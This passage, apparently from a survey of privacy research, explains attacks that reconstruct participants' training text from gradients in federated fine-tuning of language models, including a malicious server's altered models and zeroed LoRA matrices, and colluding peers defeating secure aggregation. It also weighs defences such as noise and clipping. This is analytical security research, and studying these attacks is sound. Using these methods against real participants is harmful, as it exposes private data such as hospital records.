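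In the comparison with earlier attacks, DAGER, FILM and SOMP recovered no sentence exactly, even below the hidden-dimension limit. But DAGER can't recover a sentence's last token when the model is trained to predict the next token, because the last token is only a target, not an input. A sentence that was correct except for its last token therefore counted as a failure. Shrikanth and colleagues also had to rebuild SOMP from its description because they didn't have the original code. Their results show that the new attack is better at exact recovery, but the older attacks may still have revealed some of the text.

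### How far the subtraction attack reaches

The perfect precision holds only for short texts. When Shrikanth and colleagues allowed longer Enron passages, the attack recovered all of them up to a cap of 48 tokens. Only 80% of the accepted passages were correct at 64 tokens and two thirds at 96, and a real attacker couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

The full attack also needs the model's attention and feed-forward layers to receive the same input in parallel, as in Pythia and GPT-J. In many other language models, the feed-forward layer comes after attention, so its input already depends on the surrounding words. Shrikanth and colleagues tried a reduced version on GPT-2, which has this sequential design and uses one table of weights for both input and output tokens. Across all settings, it recovered 38 of about 2,200 sentences, and 19 of the 57 sentences it accepted were wrong. On Mistral,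 which has 7 billion weights, it recovered 7 of 32 film reviews.

Shrikanth and colleagues call their setting FedAvg, the standard method of federated learning, but in their equations each participant sends a single gradient. In ordinary FedAvg, participants usually take several training steps before sending an update. The update is then a sum of gradients computed at different weights, so the attacker's candidate gradients no longer match it exactly.

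The size of the mismatch depends on how far the weights move. Suppose each step reduces a record's gradient by 1%. The gradients from ten steps then add up to about 9.6 times the first one, close to the 10 times that an attacker would expect if the weights didn't change. If each step halves the gradient, the total is about twice the first gradient. Gradients can also change direction, and a single scale for the whole sentence can't correct for that.

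Shrikanth and colleagues report that recovery did not change across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates. Their derivation doesn't cover this case, but the result is plausible if the weights barely moved. Li and Li tested their server attack on GPT-2 with participants who trained for up to 20 epochs on film reviews. ROUGE-1 stayed above 93 in every test. It was 99.8 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and about 95 at 0.0001, the highest rate they tried. So local training is not a reliable defence at low learning rates, which are common in fine-tuning. These experiments don't show what happens when participants change the model substantially before sending their updates.

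The server's method of updating the model can also stop the attack. Some servers pass the average gradient through Adam. In the first round, Adam keeps little more than the sign of each entry, so entries of 0.001 and 0.5 lead to almost the same step. The attack recovered no sentences when the server used Adam. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attacker who takes the optimiser into account might do better.

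### LoRA updates and a dishonest server

The subtraction attack assumes full fine-tuning because it needs gradients from the embedding and output layers, which LoRA normally freezes. LoRA also makes DAGER's test much weaker, because a LoRA matrix of rank r provides only r columns of gradient instead of hundreds or thousands. The test then works only if the whole batch has no more than r tokens. Typical ranks are between 1 and 64, and at rank 4 even one ordinary sentence is too long.

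*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) avoids this limit by assuming a more powerful server, which supplies an altered base model before training and altered LoRA matrices during it. Because the server also receives the victim's gradients, it needs only one round and doesn't have to wait for the finished model.

The altered model marks each position in the text by adding very large numbers to two entries of the embedding there. Its layers pass the embeddings on unchanged until the last one, which averages them. The server sets up the LoRA matrices so that each column's gradient comes mostly from the token at one chosen position. A rank-4 matrix therefore reveals four tokens, and the server uses other layers to recover the rest, four at a time. The server then subtracts the numbers that mark the position and looks up which token has the remaining embedding.

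With a rank of 4, the attack recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly from BERT and RoBERTa, a related model. On 32-token texts, it recovered about 80% of the tokens from RoBERTa, and altering the word embeddings as well increased this share. With 64 texts in a batch, it found 42% to 52% of the tokens, depending on the dataset. These percentages count tokens rather than whole texts, because the method identifies the tokens at each position in a batch but not which text each one belongs to.

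The altered model is useless for its supposed task. Sami and colleagues argue that participants may not notice in time, because federated training often runs in the background and the server needs only one update. A hospital that tested the base model before training would probably notice. Their results show that LoRA doesn't protect against a dishonest server, but they provide little evidence about an honest-but-curious one, for which small ranks still make recovery difficult.

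### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets a server add up the participants' updates without seeing any of them individually. In a simple version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If two participants have the values 2 and 5 and their secret number is 40, they send 42 and −35, which the server adds to get 7. Real protocols do this for every entry of the update and handle participants who drop out.

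Hiding individual updates from the server prevents attacks that need one participant's update, but it does not stop the subtraction attack, which starts from the total of the updates. Every participant can calculate that total from two successive joint models. A server that sees only the total could use the same attack.

Secure aggregation still helps when the total contains more text than the attack can separate. Perifanis and Pavlidis found with sketches that averaging can also hide simpler facts, such as how often each label occurs. The protection depends on how much data is in the total, so four hospitals with small batches get much less protection than a million phones.

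A dishonest server can also make the total reveal one participant's update. MineGrad does this by sending working LoRA matrices to the target and matrices full of zeros to everyone else. LoRA's two matrices are multiplied together, so if both are zero, neither receives any gradient. The other participants then contribute nothing, so the total equals the target's update. With 16-token texts, the attack recovered every token with both 25 and 100 participants. Participants could detect the attack by checking that they had all received the same model.

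### Networks without a server

Some federated systems have no central server. Each participant combines its model with those of its neighbours in a network, and secure aggregation hides the neighbours' individual models. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, September 2026) showed that colluding participants can sometimes recover those models, because each of them sees a different weighted total.

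In the easiest case, the attackers have two totals that differ only in whether they include one participant, and subtracting one from the other reveals that participant's model. Usually the attackers know neither the individual models nor the weight each one has in the totals. But the weights are simple fractions, which the attackers can scale up to small whole numbers, and the same weights apply to all of the thousands of entries in a model.

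Suppose two honest participants have models x and y, and three colluding ones see x + y, x + 2y and 2x + 3y. The attackers notice that the first two totals add up to the third in every entry. The weights on x (1, 1 and 2) and on y (1, 2 and 3) almost certainly follow the same rule, since the pattern would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence. Yu and colleagues use lattice reduction, a method from cryptography for finding short whole-number vectors, to find the rules and then the weights. Once the attackers know the weights, they can solve for x and y.

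The next table gives results for random networks in which each participant has four neighbours on average. Success means the correct weights were among the candidates the attackers found.

| Participants | Share colluding | Success | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 98% | 1,497 |
| 10 | 70% | 92% | 88 |
| 10 | 80% | 100% | 18 |
| 20 | 70% | 72% | 4,053 |
| 20 | 80% | 97% | 328 |

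These attackers need most of the network's participants to work with them. They also have to pick the right combination from the candidates, which is easier if they know which participants are connected to each other. Even then, they may not know which recovered model belongs to which participant.

Yu and colleagues also reconstructed short messages, but their participants trained a simple classifier rather than a language model. The classifier used sentence embeddings, which represent each message as one list of numbers. The attack recovered those numbers exactly, and a separate program turned them back into text with varying success. This is better evidence that secure aggregation can fail in a sparse network than that such an attacker could recover text from a large language model.

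### Noise and its cost

Several of these studies tested what happens when participants add random noise to the gradients. The noise levels in the table are the standard deviations of the noise added to each gradient entry. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaced DAGER's strict test with a search that gradually moves embeddings towards the part of the space that the gradient covers, so small errors do less harm.

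| Attack | Model | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrikanth and colleagues | Pythia, 160 million weights | Every level tested | No exact sentences, compared with 78.1% without noise |
| Li and Li, one film review | GPT-2 | 0.00001 | ROUGE-1 of 78.1 |
| Li and Li, one film review | GPT-2 | 0.0005 | ROUGE-1 of 9.6 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | Up to 0.001 | ROUGE-1 above 70 |
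| Sami and colleagues | RoBERTa | Up to 1 | High accuracy |

These noise levels aren't directly comparable, because the size of the gradients varies with the model and the task. MineGrad tolerates so much noise partly because its altered model produces very large gradients. It failed when Sami and colleagues clipped the gradients to 1. Clipping alone had no effect on the subtraction attack, which can find a sentence's gradient whatever scale the gradients share. DP-SGD uses both clipping and noise.

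Noise that stops one attack may not stop another. Kalikman and colleagues still recovered much of the text at noise levels where DAGER recovered almost nothing. *AEGIS* (2026) defends against DAGER by masking parts of the gradient, but it likewise offers no guarantee against attacks that use other parts. It reports that masking never made a model's predictions of new text worse.

Kalikman and colleagues describe their results as the first successful text reconstructions in federated learning defended by differential privacy. The value of ε depends on the clipping limit, the batch size and the number of steps as well as the noise level. With a clipping limit of 1, σ = 1 and a batch of 16 records, DP-SGD adds noise of about 0.06 to each entry of the average gradient, which is about 60 times the level at which their attack still scored above 70. The attack's success at low noise therefore doesn't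 contradict the guarantee that DP-SGD gives at higher noise.

Shrikanth and colleagues, Li and Li, and Sami and colleagues measured how noise affects recovery, but they did not calculate an ε for their noise or measure how much it harms the fine-tuned model. The nearest figures for that harm come from the DP-SGD tests on altered base models, where it ranged from slightly worse text prediction to the loss of almost all ability to solve maths problems. Those models were not trained by federated learning, so the figures are only a rough guide.

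The amount of noise needed in federated learning also depends on whether the server sees individual updates. Suppose 100 participants want noise with a standard deviation of 10 in everything the server sees. If the server sees each update, every participant has to add that much noise, and the standard deviation of the noise in the total grows to 100. If secure aggregation hides the individual updates, each participant can add noise with a standard deviation of only 1, and the total has the required 10. Combining noise with secure aggregation therefore gives the same protection with a tenth of the noise, as long as the participants add their shares and don't reveal them to the attacker.
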